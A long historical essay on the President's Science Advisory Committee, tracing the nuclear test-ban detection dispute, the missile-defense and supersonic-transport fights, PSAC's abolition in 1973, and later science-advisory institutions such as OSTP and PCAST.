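The Logan and Blanca explosions showed that analysts had overestimated Rainier's signal. Seven permanent stations fairly near the test site had recorded Rainier, and three at similar distances had recorded nothing. The analysts had averaged the seven readings and disregarded the other three stations. All ten stations, together with seven temporary ones, recorded Logan and Blanca, and the new readings showed that the original seven tended to read unusually high. The analysts lowered Rainier's magnitude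 from 4.25 to 4.06. Because the scale is logarithmic, this meant that the ground had moved only about two-thirds as much as they had thought. Weaker earthquakes are more common, so an explosion of a given size had to be distinguished from many more earthquakes than expected. The first push of the seismic wave also had to be three times as strong as the background noise to be seen, whereas the Geneva scientists had assumed that twice was enough.

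Killian and Fisk explained this to senior officials on December 30. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, the seismologists who reviewed the data had concluded that the Geneva report's statements about five kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT." PSAC supplied a paper with five alternatives: ban only atmospheric tests, improve the network, use inspections more cleverly, allow underground tests below a certain size, or give up on a ban. The Atomic Energy Commission sent a letter urging a ban on atmospheric tests only. PSAC answered that this would deal with fallout but would probably do little in the long run to slow weapons development. It also wrote that technical grounds alone could not settle how well the threat of inspection would deter cheating.

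Killian appointed a new panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner to see whether the network could be improved. Eight of its fourteen members were geophysicists, so it had the expertise that Bethe's panel had lacked. It estimated that the Geneva network would leave about 1,500 earthquakes a year ambiguous at five kilotons and above, compared with the original estimate of 20 to 100. The number would fall to about 300 if each station had 100 seismometers instead of ten and analysts used clues besides the first motion.

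Even the correction was uncertain. Some PSAC members later felt the committee had approved the new Rainier estimate too hastily. Wolfgang Panofsky told Congress in 1960 that good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. The uncertainty in extending those counts to the Soviet Union was larger than the change Hardtack II had caused.

Teller's side raised a more damaging objection. After the Geneva conference, he asked scientists at Livermore and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force, to look for ways to hide a test. PSAC was due to visit Livermore in January 1959, and Teller wanted to show its members that the network would not work. Most of the early ideas were fanciful. One was to explode the bomb inside a container that would expand like a lung.

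Then Albert Latter of RAND reconsidered exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, an idea Bethe had rejected at Geneva. An ordinary buried explosion crushes the rock around it and sends out strong waves. Latter calculated that in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be so low that the rock would spring back undamaged and most of the shock would stay at the site. He found that Bethe's mathematics did not cover this case, though he found no error in it.

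Latter estimated that the method could make the seismic signal 300 times weaker. PSAC's members accepted the theory almost at once, and Bethe put the figure at 700 during the Berkner panel's discussions. It was much less clear whether anyone could dig a large enough cavity. To hide ten kilotons this way, the Soviets would have needed a spherical cavity 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground, which would have meant removing about 24 million cubic feet of rock without being noticed. As late as September 1965, the United States had not tested the idea with a nuclear explosion.

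Secrecy badly distorted the public debate. Officials did not release Latter's paper until December 22, 1959, partly because they feared teaching the Soviets how to cheat. In its report, released in June, the Berkner panel said only that such methods could weaken the signal "by a factor of ten or more." For most of 1959, therefore, opponents of a ban who knew about the cavity could not raise it in public, and supporters could not answer it. Those opponents had to argue instead from the Hardtack data, which worried them less.

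The scientists met their Soviet counterparts again in Geneva late in 1959. The Soviets disputed the American interpretation of the Hardtack data and argued that there would be fewer ambiguous earthquakes than the first conference had estimated, not more. Some of the Americans thought parts of this analysis were dishonest, but they too were under pressure to be consistent with their government's position. Bethe argued that scientists knew more about seismic instruments than they had in 1958, then immediately argued that the future control commission's experts would know no more than he and his colleagues did.

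The negotiators never solved the underground problem. In the spring of 1960 the United States proposed a partial ban and a temporary halt to the tests the ban would not cover. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground testing legal. This outcome was close to what the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted in December 1958.

### What rival experts caught and what they missed

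Both sides made weak claims, and in each case an expert with the same clearances exposed them. York had worked out the weight of the clean bomb. Bethe could dispute Teller's account of the military need for testing, and Latter found the gap in Bethe's argument about cavities. Bethe deserves some credit for accepting a result that hurt his own cause and then calculating that the effect was even larger. The quarrel was unpleasant, but Eisenhower would have been worse informed if he had listened only to Teller or only to PSAC.

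PSAC's side still made a serious mistake in 1958. It supported an international agreement whose estimates for underground tests rested on one small explosion, and it gave little thought to what a clever cheater might do. Jacobson and Stein conclude that hopes for a more orderly world may have kept the scientists from qualifying their answers properly. They also blame the officials, who spent little time on detection and lacked the training to see how weak a precise-looking number could be. The lack of seismologists on Bethe's panel probably mattered too. In June 1958 a Senate subcommittee published replies from 35 seismologists, geologists and geophysicists, several of whom said that nobody yet knew enough to generalize.

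Later tests gave neither side much reason for confidence. In December 1961 the United States set off a five-kiloton nuclear explosion, named Gnome, in a New Mexico salt bed. Scientists had predicted a weaker seismic signal than the same explosion would produce in Nevada's volcanic rock. The signal was several times stronger, and stations in Sweden, Finland and Japan detected it. But when American scientists calculated the depth from the seismic data, they got 80 miles instead of 1,200 feet, and would have classified the explosion as an earthquake if they hadn't already known what it was.

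The dispute also brought a lot of money to seismology research. The Berkner panel asked for more than $52 million over two years, and Congress provided about $51 million for the program, Vela, in its first two budget years. The money paid for a test station in Oklahoma that performed better than expected and for modern instruments at 125 stations around the world. The request was reasonable, since ignorance of seismology had caused the dispute, but most of the panel's members were geophysicists recommending a large increase in spending on their own field.

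### Members' ties to companies, laboratories and universities

Nearly everyone who advised on nuclear testing worked for an institution with an interest in the outcome. Teller ran Livermore, which existed to design weapons and needed tests to do so. PSAC's members and panel chairmen had similar connections.

| Adviser | Outside post | What the institution had at stake |
|---|---|---|
| James Fisk | Vice president, Bell Telephone Laboratories | Developed missile defenses for the Army |
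| Herbert York | Director, Livermore, until 1958 | Designed and tested nuclear weapons |
| Jerome Wiesner | Professor, MIT | Ran an air-defense laboratory for the military |
| Wolfgang Panofsky | Laboratory director, Stanford | Wanted federal money for a particle accelerator |
| Richard Garwin | Physicist, IBM | Sold computers to the government |

These ties did not determine advisers' views. York, who came from the same laboratory as Teller, joined Bethe's panel in finding that a ban could be monitored. But a reader of a secret report could not easily tell whether an adviser had set aside his employer's interest.

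Garwin's arrangement with IBM shows how informal the protections could be. When the company hired him in 1952, it agreed that he could spend a third of his time advising the government. Until he began to testify before Congress, he told IBM about this work only in general terms and after the fact. This made it hard for the company to influence his advice, but it also left Garwin to judge for himself when IBM had an interest in the outcome.

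PSAC members' largest shared interest was in research funding. Federal funding for universities rose from $127 million in 1957 to $564 million in 1964, and Hamblin describes PSAC as instrumental in the increase. There was a good case for the increase, because the country needed more scientists. But most members came from universities that received the money, and PSAC faced no opponent like Teller to argue that physics already had enough. PSAC challenged other people's programs when it advised on missiles and test bans, but only budget officials had a strong reason to challenge its advice on research funding.

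### The 1962 conflict-of-interest law

For most of PSAC's early years, the conflict-of-interest rules did not suit part-time advisers. The rules came from criminal statutes, some from the nineteenth century, that Congress had written with full-time officials in mind. Read literally, the statutes could get a professor into trouble for advising one agency while dealing with another on behalf of his university.

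Congress replaced the earlier conflict-of-interest laws in October 1962 with a law that took effect the following January. It created the category of "special government employee" for people who serve the government for no more than 130 days a year. PSAC's regular meetings took up about 22 days a year. Such an adviser could keep his outside job and faced looser limits on representing others before the government. But it became a crime for him to take part, as an adviser, in a "particular matter" that affected his own finances or his employer's. The official who appointed him could grant an exemption if the adviser disclosed the interest in advance and the official judged it too small to affect his advice.

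The conflict-of-interest law works well for decisions about contracts. If PSAC was comparing two missile radars, an employee of the company that built one of them should have stayed out of the comparison or obtained an exemption. The law applies poorly to most of PSAC's work, which concerned broad policies that affect thousands of institutions, such as a test ban or total federal spending on science. It also doesn't cover a scientist's loyalty to his field or his reluctance to admit that he was wrong in an earlier report.

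### Would people with no stake have known enough?

Defenders of PSAC's membership usually argue that people with no connection to weapons knew too little to be useful. The test-ban dispute partly supports this. Bethe could correct Teller because he had worked on the same bombs, and a RAND scientist found the cavity method while working at the request of a committed opponent of the ban. A panel of chemists with no stake in weapons would probably have neither corrected Teller nor found the cavity method.

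But this defense is weaker than its supporters think. Every member of Bethe's panel worked on weapons or on detecting them, yet the panel lacked the knowledge it most needed, which seismologists had. Most seismologists had no part in the weapons program in early 1958. The panel's organizers had treated people with bomb experience as experts on every question about bombs.

There is also evidence that advisers' opinions matched their institutional connections. Primack and von Hippel cite a study by Anne Cahn of the scientists who advised on missile defense. With very few exceptions, the only presidential advisers who supported deployment also advised the Defense Department. The only members of Pentagon panels who opposed it also advised the president. Advising an agency may have changed their minds, or each side may have picked people who already agreed with it. Cahn also found that supporters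 and opponents differed strongly in their general political outlook, which makes the second explanation plausible. Either way, a president who heard from only one of these groups would have got a predictable answer.

Pesticides provide a better test of whether outsiders could learn enough. In 1962 the biologist Rachel Carson argued in *Silent Spring* that DDT and similar chemicals were building up in animals and people. Her critics cited reports by National Academy of Sciences committees. Several committee members had close ties to the Agriculture Department and to pesticide manufacturers, and the reports included only what the whole subcommittee agreed on. One report had two pages on the wildlife killed by farm pesticides, when American farmers were using an estimated three billion pounds of pesticide preparations a year.

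PSAC's panel on pesticides had three PSAC members, four university scientists, the director of a state agricultural research station and a conservationist. None came from a pesticide company. Over eight months they questioned Agriculture Department officials, company scientists and, for most of a day, Carson. Their May 1963 report called for an orderly reduction in the use of long-lasting pesticides, with the goal of eliminating the toxic ones.

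The pesticides panel heard from the manufacturers without giving them a vote, and its members learned enough to disagree with the companies. Much of the evidence on pesticides was public, so biologists across the country could check it. Bethe's panel did not have this advantage, because in 1958 almost everyone who had studied the secret data on nuclear explosions worked for the weapons program or for the effort to detect Soviet tests.

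## How PSAC lost influence and was abolished, 1961 to 1973

Two years before the pesticides report, PSAC lost a much larger argument with President Kennedy. In April 1961, after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person to orbit the earth, Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the government's space council, to find a space project in which the United States could beat the Soviets. Johnson favored landing people on the Moon, and in May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to doing so by the end of the decade.

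Most of PSAC's members thought a moon landing was a poor use of money. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, recalled in a January 1972 discussion with Kistiakowsky that they did not believe a large program of human spaceflight "made any sense scientifically," and that they kept telling the administration so (*Presidential Advisors*, The Harvard Crimson). They eventually accepted Kennedy's judgment that the landing was politically necessary.

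Kennedy wanted the moon landing for national prestige, and PSAC's members had no special authority on what prestige was worth. Still, he had gone ahead with the most expensive technical project of the decade against the advice of his own scientists. The argument also had a lasting effect on Johnson. Kistiakowsky thought Johnson had come to see the scientific community as against him, and Wiesner replied that this was because they were.

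PSAC also faced more competition from the Pentagon, partly because of its own success. The office of the director of research and engineering, which PSAC had supported in 1958, became a powerful source of technical advice. According to the *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, the director ranked just below the deputy secretary of defense, and a board of 24 scientists and engineers, mainly from defense-related industries, sent its advice through his office. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, added a staff of civilian analysts who compared the cost and military value of competing weapons. McNamara could now give the president the kind of comparison that Eisenhower had needed PSAC to provide. Garwin maintains that the White House needed PSAC as much as before, even after the departments had their own chief scientists.

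In 1962 Kennedy gave the science adviser's staff a firmer legal basis through a reorganization plan that made it the Office of Science and Technology (the "science office" below). The plan also gave the office some of the National Science Foundation's duties, including evaluating federal research programs. This change became important in a 1971 court case.

The pesticides report shows what PSAC could still do when a president wanted its advice and was willing to publish it. Garwin had started the process in 1962 by handing out Rachel Carson's magazine articles at a PSAC meeting. Kennedy released the panel's report on May 15, 1963, and noted that he had already asked the responsible agencies to carry out its recommendations. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* credits this report and a broader PSAC study of pollution two years later with starting to turn federal policy away from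 mass spraying campaigns. The change was slow. While the panel was still meeting, the Agriculture Department sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, with a chemical considerably more toxic than DDT, despite the panel's vigorous objections. Environmental groups then needed another decade to curb the commercial misuse of long-lasting pesticides. PSAC also benefited from the public alarm Carson had already raised, as the panel acknowledged.

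### Johnson and Vietnam

By the time Johnson became president in November 1963, he had disagreed with PSAC for several years, including over the Moon landing and a supersonic airliner. Wiesner wanted the United States to join the British and French in building one, but Johnson wanted a faster American plane and got his way.

Donald Hornig succeeded Wiesner as science adviser in 1964. Kennedy had once told a reporter that PSAC and the science adviser kept the government from going all one way. Wiesner did not think Johnson felt a need for such help, and said that PSAC had less influence on military technology under Johnson than under Eisenhower or Kennedy.

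The Vietnam War caused the most tension. PSAC's members doubted that superior technology would win it, as Hamblin notes in reviewing Wang's history, but they also tried to help fight it. Three of PSAC's panels worked intensively on the war. Garwin's panel on military aircraft, for example, helped develop a way to use radio navigation to place sensors at known positions and then direct bombs to targets near them.

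Some of the officials who most needed this work did not know it existed. In late 1969 Chester Cooper, a former member of the White House national security staff, told PSAC's Vietnam panel how the government had made its decisions on the war. Garwin wrote to his colleagues that Cooper had not known of PSAC while working in the White House, although its experts met in the same building.

Scientists outside PSAC had no more success in changing the course of the war. In the summer of 1966 Jason, a group of mostly academic physicists who advised the Defense Department, concluded in a secret report that bombing North Vietnam was ineffective. McNamara attached the conclusions to a memorandum opposing heavier bombing, but Johnson was not persuaded. The scientists also proposed a barrier of electronic sensors along South Vietnam's northern borders as a better way than bombing to stop enemy supplies.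 The government adopted part of this proposal but continued the bombing. *The Advisor's Dilemma* (1974), a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent*, reports that one of the study's leaders said he had been "a dupe" and that he resigned from all his government advisory posts.

PSAC's influence on missile defense declined at about the same time. In October 1965, a PSAC panel under the Princeton physicist Marvin Goldberger reviewed a system that the Army and Bell Laboratories had designed against future Chinese missiles, and advised against building it (declassified documents in Burr 2000, *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*). The panel argued that China could use submarines or cruise missiles instead, and that the Soviets might respond by building more missiles and better decoys. McNamara accepted the panel's main arguments, and the pressure to build the system eased for a while.

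By 1967 military leaders and members of Congress were pressing Johnson to build a missile defense, because the Soviets had put one around Moscow. McNamara brought the present and former science advisers and Pentagon research directors to the White House, and all but one of them told Johnson not to build one. In September McNamara nevertheless announced a limited system, called Sentinel, to defend against China. In the same speech he cited the scientists' unanimous opposition to a larger system against the Soviet Union, but did not mention that nearly all of them had opposed the limited one too.

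### Missile defense becomes a public argument

Scientists with access to military secrets had argued about weapons in private, with a few exceptions such as Bethe's Senate testimony in 1958. Kistiakowsky thought this changed in 1963, when the Kennedy administration asked him and other former officials to testify for the partial test ban treaty. He had vague qualms but agreed because he would be supporting the administration. The next time he and his colleagues testified on a major weapons question, they opposed the administration.

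In March 1969, Killian, Kistiakowsky, Bethe and York told a Senate subcommittee that they opposed Sentinel. Richard Nixon, president for less than two months, had not yet announced his own policy. On March 14 he kept most of the system, renamed it Safeguard, and moved its planned sites away from cities, mainly to protect American Minuteman nuclear missiles in underground silos. The Defense Department first consulted PSAC about the decision three days after Nixon announced it.

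Some PSAC members wanted to testify against Safeguard and asked Lee DuBridge, Nixon's first science adviser, whether they should resign first. In Garwin's account, DuBridge asked Nixon and reported that they should stay, because Congress ought to hear their personal views. But the administration also asked members to keep their opposition confidential, so they had good reason to be unsure what it would tolerate.

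The Pentagon made the quarrel worse by exaggerating how much outside advice it had taken. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Senate subcommittee that he had consulted Panofsky, who had once led PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. Panofsky testified two days later that they had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained why he thought Safeguard was a mistake. The Senate approved the first sites later that year only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie.

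PSAC continued to analyze Safeguard inside the government. In December 1969 the physicist Sidney Drell, who now chaired its Strategic Military Panel, sent DuBridge the panel's conclusions on whether the system could protect Minuteman. The Army's analysts had assumed that the number of Soviet warheads able to destroy a silo would grow from about 240 to 1,500 by mid-1974, and they wanted at least 300 Minuteman missiles to survive an attack. The first phase of Safeguard would save no more than 20 missiles. If the threat then grew to 3,000 warheads, a different system with many smaller radars might protect the 300 missiles for 35 to 50 percent of the cost of an expanded Safeguard. But no alternative would be ready by 1974 either, and the panel wanted the government to study other solutions, such as moving the missiles to different kinds of bases.

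DuBridge passed Drell's letter to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. In a covering analysis, *PSAC Strategic Military Panel Comments on Minuteman ABM Defense*, Kissinger's assistant Lynn (1970) described the panel's technical arguments as strong and warned that a leak would help the system's opponents. Kissinger wrote in the margin, "We must get PSAC out of strategy."

Burr thinks that PSAC exaggerated the danger to Minuteman, since even 100 surviving missiles could have done horrible damage. He also explains that Kissinger had little interest in the details because he wanted Safeguard partly as something to bargain with in arms control talks, where even a flawed system could be useful. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses to two sites each. Kissinger could count this as a success, but the Soviets had their own reasons to avoid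 a race. PSAC had assessed how well Safeguard would protect missiles, which was only part of what the White House wanted to know.

In 1970 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators that a group of scientists, including critics of Safeguard, had found that the system would do the job the department wanted. Drell and Goldberger, both members of the group, wrote to the subcommittee that Foster's statement misrepresented their report. Goldberger then testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless," meaning that it made no sense from any angle.

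### The supersonic transport and Garwin's testimony

The government was to pay for developing the supersonic transport, a passenger plane that would fly faster than sound. According to *The Supersonic Transport* (1974), another chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, Kennedy told Congress in 1963 that the project might have to end if the technology failed, the economics were poor or the noise disturbed too many people.

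By 1969 all of these problems were serious. To make the plane more economical, Boeing had let its weight grow from a target of 350,000 pounds to 750,000. A heavier plane makes a stronger sonic boom, the shock wave heard on the ground when a supersonic plane passes over. The expected boom at cruising speed had grown to two pounds of pressure per square foot, above Kennedy's limit of 1.5. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had tested weaker booms, of about 1.3 pounds, over Oklahoma City eight times a day for five months. At the end, only 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with them.

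Nixon ordered two reviews soon after he took office. In the first, working groups of government officials produced highly unfavorable reports. For the second, Garwin, then a PSAC member, led a panel of outside experts. The panel recommended that the government end the development contracts and stop supporting the prototype. On September 23, 1969, about six months after receiving both reviews, Nixon announced that the project would go ahead because he wanted the country to keep its lead in air transport.

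Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin got the officials' reports released that autumn, but the White House kept Garwin's report secret. DuBridge wrote to Reuss in April 1970 that it would be "unfortunate" to give the impression that Garwin's report was highly critical.

DuBridge had advised against the project in March 1969. A year later he told a senator that the president had taken a broader view, and that he now shared Nixon's faith in American industry's ability to solve the plane's problems. To another member of Congress he said, "I am a soldier." The science adviser led a committee of independent scientists but was also a presidential aide, so when the president rejected the committee's advice, the adviser had to choose between the president and the committee. This weakness in PSAC's design had mattered little under Eisenhower. Edward David, who replaced DuBridge in September 1970,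 continued to withhold the report and campaigned for the plane.

Congressional committees learned about the report after DuBridge mentioned it in public, and they invited Garwin to testify. He discussed the aircraft but kept the report confidential. He described how, each time Boeing failed to meet the terms of its contract, the FAA wrote easier ones. He also calculated that one supersonic transport taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets that met the new standard for ordinary planes. The supersonic plane's noise level was 125 decibels and the standard was 108, and a difference of 17 decibels means about 50 times as much sound power.

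Garwin then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited the plane's supporters in Congress. In 1970 the House approved money for the project by 176 votes to 172. The Senate voted against the funding that December, 52 to 41, and both houses ended the project the following spring, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on it.

It is hard to tell how much Garwin contributed to this. *The Supersonic Transport* gives more credit to William Shurcliff, who helped run a particle accelerator at Harvard and MIT. Shurcliff had been organizing opposition in his spare time since 1967, using only public information, and his group grew to about 4,000 members. Garwin's White House service brought extra attention to his views, but the campaign did not depend on inside information.

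### Soucie v. David

Gary Soucie, executive director of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, sued for Garwin's report under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal agency records. The district court ruled against him, holding that the science office was part of the president's staff and not an "agency," and that executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential, protected the report.

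On April 13, 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington reversed this decision, according to ELR's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971). It held that the science office was an agency and that the report was an agency record. The office counted as an agency because the 1962 reorganization had given it the job of evaluating federal programs as well as advising the president. Without ordering the report's release, the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether any of the act's exemptions protected all or part of it.

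The government released the report in August 1971, before the lower court could settle this. The release came too late to affect the votes on the plane, but the ruling still mattered for any president who wanted confidential advice, because officials could no longer assume that the science office's closeness to the president protected its documents from disclosure.

### The abolition, and why the law allowed it

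Nixon won reelection in November 1972. On January 5, 1973, he announced that he would reduce his staff, and on January 26 he sent Congress *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973). The plan abolished the science office and the space council, along with two bodies that dealt with emergencies and civil defense. Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, took over the science office's duties and became science adviser while keeping his existing job. Nixon wrote that the president would rely mainly on the Defense Department for advice on military technology.

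The plan does not mention PSAC. Nixon ended the committee at the same time, according to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Federal Policy, Plans and Organization for Science and Technology* (1974). He could do this by his own decision, without a plan, because no statute required a president to have such a committee. The four-year terms applied to individual members and did not protect the committee itself. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulated how committees operated but did not oblige a president to keep one.

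The science office had slightly more protection because the 1962 plan that created it had the force of law. To abolish it, Nixon had to submit a new plan, which would take effect unless the House or the Senate voted against it within 60 days. One committee in each house reviewed the plan briefly, and neither house stopped it. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics later called this "tantamount to congressional approval."

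Congress had also lost some of its interest in science by then. Nearly all the special committees it had set up in the 1960s to deal with science had disappeared. Research and development had fallen from 12.6 percent of federal spending in 1965 to about half that share by 1974.

### Why Nixon did it

Many scientists believed that Nixon was punishing them for disloyalty. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, a thesis on the period, also concludes that public opposition from some leading scientists led him to dismantle the advisory system. Kissinger's note in the margin is the best single piece of written evidence for this view, and Burr reports that the former science advisers' attacks on Safeguard angered both Kissinger and Nixon. Garwin, more cautiously, writes that the missile-defense dispute "probably" contributed, and that some of Nixon's staff were certainly unhappy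 about the testimony on both projects.

But this evidence comes mostly from 1969 and 1970, and the White House did not shut PSAC's scientists out completely after that. In August 1971, the month the White House released the report on the supersonic transport, Garwin and Drell, who had both testified against administration projects, secretly briefed Kissinger on spy satellites, and he took their advice. Nixon's staff also used PSAC when its advice was convenient. Kissinger asked it to study chemical and biological weapons, and after Nixon renounced offensive biological weapons, the PSAC panel asked whether this included toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon extended the ban to cover them. Garwin admits that the panel's technical work played only a small part in the original decision.

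A second explanation is that PSAC had already lost most of its usefulness to the president. The evidence for this goes back further and does not depend on anyone's anger. It includes Johnson's decision on Sentinel, Wiesner's recollections, Garwin's 1969 letter about Cooper, and the fact that the Pentagon consulted PSAC only after Nixon had chosen Safeguard. But a committee can last for years with little influence, as PSAC's predecessor did under Truman, and Nixon could simply have ignored PSAC.

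Nixon gave Congress an administrative explanation: the departments had become better at managing research, and his staff should concentrate on general policy. The plan partly supports this explanation, because it also closed bodies that had nothing to do with missile defense or the supersonic transport. The explanation also fits the timing better than the other theories do. But Nixon had good reason to present the change this way whatever his motives were. He estimated that closing the science office and the space council would together save just over $2 million a year. Leaving military advice to the Pentagon also gave Kissinger what he had asked for in 1970.

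Nixon also seems to have disliked academics in general. On a White House tape from December 14, 1972, six weeks before he sent the plan to Congress, he told Kissinger that "the professors are the enemy." But he was not talking about PSAC, and his dislike did not stop him from appointing Stever, a former university president, so the remark is weak evidence of why he closed the committee.

These explanations are compatible, and none of the documents records Nixon giving a reason for ending PSAC itself. Most likely, the reorganization provided the occasion, and after years of quarrels and neglect nobody with influence in the White House wanted to exempt PSAC. Wang's history supports this reading, since it traces the decline back to Kennedy. If it is correct, silence about Safeguard and the supersonic transport might have delayed the abolition, but it would not have restored the influence PSAC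 had under Eisenhower.

### Should an adviser dissent in public?

The usual argument for silence is that a president will not speak frankly to an adviser who may appear before a hostile committee the next month. The president also has to weigh matters outside the adviser's field, and voters can hold him responsible for the result. Some professional bodies took a strict view of confidentiality. In 1971 the Operations Research Society of America, whose members analyze military and business decisions, told members to follow their client's confidentiality rules and to report only to the client unless the client authorized more.

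An adviser who speaks out may also lose the chance to help with the next decision, and a more obedient person may replace him. *The Advisor's Dilemma* treats this as a serious worry but argues that advisers overestimate their future influence. They know from experience how hard it is to change a policy now but imagine it will be easier later, so some stay quiet to protect their influence until nobody wants their advice anymore.

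Primack and von Hippel also reject the comparison of an adviser with a lawyer who keeps a client's secrets. The client's opponent can hire another lawyer, but the executive branch had most of the experts and much of the information. They argue that an adviser owes his first loyalty to the public and should speak out when a policy threatens public health or welfare, or when officials distort a public debate by misrepresenting or suppressing information. The White House's handling of Garwin's report fits the second case well.

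Some evidence suggests that speaking out works. In the introduction to *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) write that in every controversy they studied, scientists' public activities influenced the outcome much more than confidential advice did. But they chose controversies that had become national debates, where private advice was most likely to have failed. The satellite that Garwin and Drell recommended to Kissinger, for example, would not have appeared in the book because its existence was secret.

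Garwin's conduct answers some of the objections. He waited for an invitation, and he argued from the plane's noise and design without revealing what his panel had told Nixon. Congress was deciding whether to fund the plane, and it could not decide properly while the administration withheld one of its most thorough reviews. He and Bethe were similarly careful with their 1968 article on missile defense, which they got the Defense Department to clear for publication only after pressing officials hard.

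The objection that other advisers may suffer for one person's dissent is harder to answer. Garwin kept his access to Kissinger, at least on satellites, but a president who expects opposition from some members of a committee may stop consulting all of them. Lynn's analysis shows this fear in 1970, when he worried that the panel's findings would leak even though Drell had sent them through confidential channels. The White House had helped create the problem by citing scientists in support of projects they opposed, because an adviser who then stayed silent risked appearing to agree.

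## Laws and institutions that followed PSAC, 1972 to 2026

In October 1972, three months before he closed PSAC, Nixon signed one law that opened advisory committees to the public and another that gave Congress its own technical staff. They addressed two problems that the fight over the supersonic transport had exposed: the White House could hide a report it disliked, and most of the experts Congress could consult worked for the executive branch. In 1976 a third law brought a science office back to the White House.

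### Open meetings and balanced membership

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) covers most groups of outside experts that a president or an agency sets up for advice, including today's PCAST and NAIAC. Each committee needs a charter stating its purpose and expires after two years unless officials renew it or Congress has provided otherwise. It must keep minutes, announce its meetings at least 15 days ahead and let the public attend. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents.

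The law has wide exceptions. Officials can close a meeting to protect national security or privacy. The law does not apply to committees of the CIA or the Federal Reserve, or to groups made up entirely of federal employees. In practice, the most important exception is for subcommittees that report to a parent committee. PCAST's working groups do much of its drafting, and *Public advocates, private advisors* explains that these groups do not have to publish their materials. The Freedom of Information Act also generally allows their drafts to be withheld, because they are written before officials make a decision.

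PSAC never had to adapt to these rules, because FACA took effect the same month Nixon announced his reorganization. It probably could have adapted, since its panels did most of the work and would often have counted as subcommittees, and it could have closed its meetings on missiles and nuclear tests. Subjects like pesticides would have been harder, because no military secret justified closing the meetings.

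Critics of FACA usually complain that people speak less frankly in public. A scientist who publicly says the president's favorite program will fail makes news, and one who admits to not understanding a question may look foolish. PCAST's history offers some evidence on this. George H. W. Bush created the council in 1990. White House lawyers concluded that his science adviser could close its meetings, and it held 11 closed meetings in three years. Then a group of publishers sued for the records. The White House had to release the agendas and minutes, and in December 1992, a month before Bush left office, it published all seven of the council's reports at once. Over the next 16 years, PCAST held only one closed meeting of the full council.

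Barack Obama's PCAST closed part of each of its 46 meetings to the public, and Obama often attended. It produced 36 reports and letters in eight years, compared with 23 under Bill Clinton and 18 under George W. Bush. The closed sessions may not explain the higher output, because Obama's council also had more money and a more interested president. They do show that FACA allows private advice if someone plans for it.

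FACA has done less about conflicts of interest. Its balance rule is supposed to keep special interests from controlling a committee, but the president has wide discretion over what counts as balance. In 2006 George W. Bush added 14 members from computing, telecommunications and related fields to PCAST, which helped give industry a clear majority. PCAST members are also "special government employees" under the 1962 conflict-of-interest law. That law works mainly as a disclosure rule for them, because each member receives a waiver for financial conflicts on the ground that the government's need for the member's services outweighs the risk.

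### A science office created by Congress

For three years after the reorganization, Guyford Stever advised the president while running the National Science Foundation. In May 1976, with President Gerald Ford's support, Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in the Executive Office of the President, with a director who needs Senate confirmation.

Most OSTP directors have also held the title of assistant to the president. As directors they testify before Congress, and as assistants they give confidential advice that executive privilege protects. Holding both titles makes it clearer which conversations Congress may ask about. This helps with one of the problems faced by Lee DuBridge, who had to defend Nixon's policy to members of Congress while leading a committee that opposed it, but it doesn't help an adviser who thinks the president is wrong.

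The 1976 law also set up a presidential committee of outside experts, somewhat like PSAC, but President Jimmy Carter abolished it the next year through a reorganization plan. Ronald Reagan had a White House Science Council, which reported to the science adviser instead of the president. The council played almost no part in Reagan's decision to seek a defense against nuclear missiles, which he announced in March 1983. OSTP had existed for seven years by then, but Reagan did not have to consult it or its outside experts, even on a major technical question.

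Congress had created OSTP, but in fiscal year 2012 it cut the office's budget by a third after congressional leaders accused the office of breaking a ban on official dealings with China. The Energy Department then took over PCAST's costs, and the council had more money than before.

PCAST has no more legal protection than PSAC had. Each president creates it by executive order and has to renew it every two years, and members serve only as long as the president wants them. Still, every president since 1990 has had one. In Donald Trump's first term, the council had just 14 members, who took their seats more than two years after the inauguration and never met with Trump as a group.

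PCAST has also been much cheaper to run than PSAC. Before 2012 it spent about $600,000 a year on average, while PSAC's budget, adjusted for inflation, was more than $10 million. Clinton's council was so short of funds that one member, David Shaw, paid for a report on educational technology himself. PSAC's larger budget paid for a permanent staff and for panels that could return to a program year after year. PCAST has usually had one or two executive directors and some policy fellows.

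### What the 2024 study found about PCAST

*Public advocates, private advisors* draws on interviews with 19 former council members who served under presidents from George H. W. Bush to Trump, as well as published reports, charters, news coverage, and archival letters and memos from 1989 to 2023. It assesses each president's council on four criteria, including independence and publicity.

They concluded that every president's PCAST had done two jobs. It shaped policy, and it also gave the president visible support from eminent scientists.

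The best evidence that PCAST shaped policy comes from Obama's term. A 2015 report on hearing technology led the Food and Drug Administration to allow the sale of hearing aids without a prescription. The study also traces a White House office for pandemic preparedness, created in 2015, to the council's first report, on the H1N1 flu. Obama had picked pandemics as a priority from a list of topics PCAST's members had prepared, so he was already interested when he received the report.

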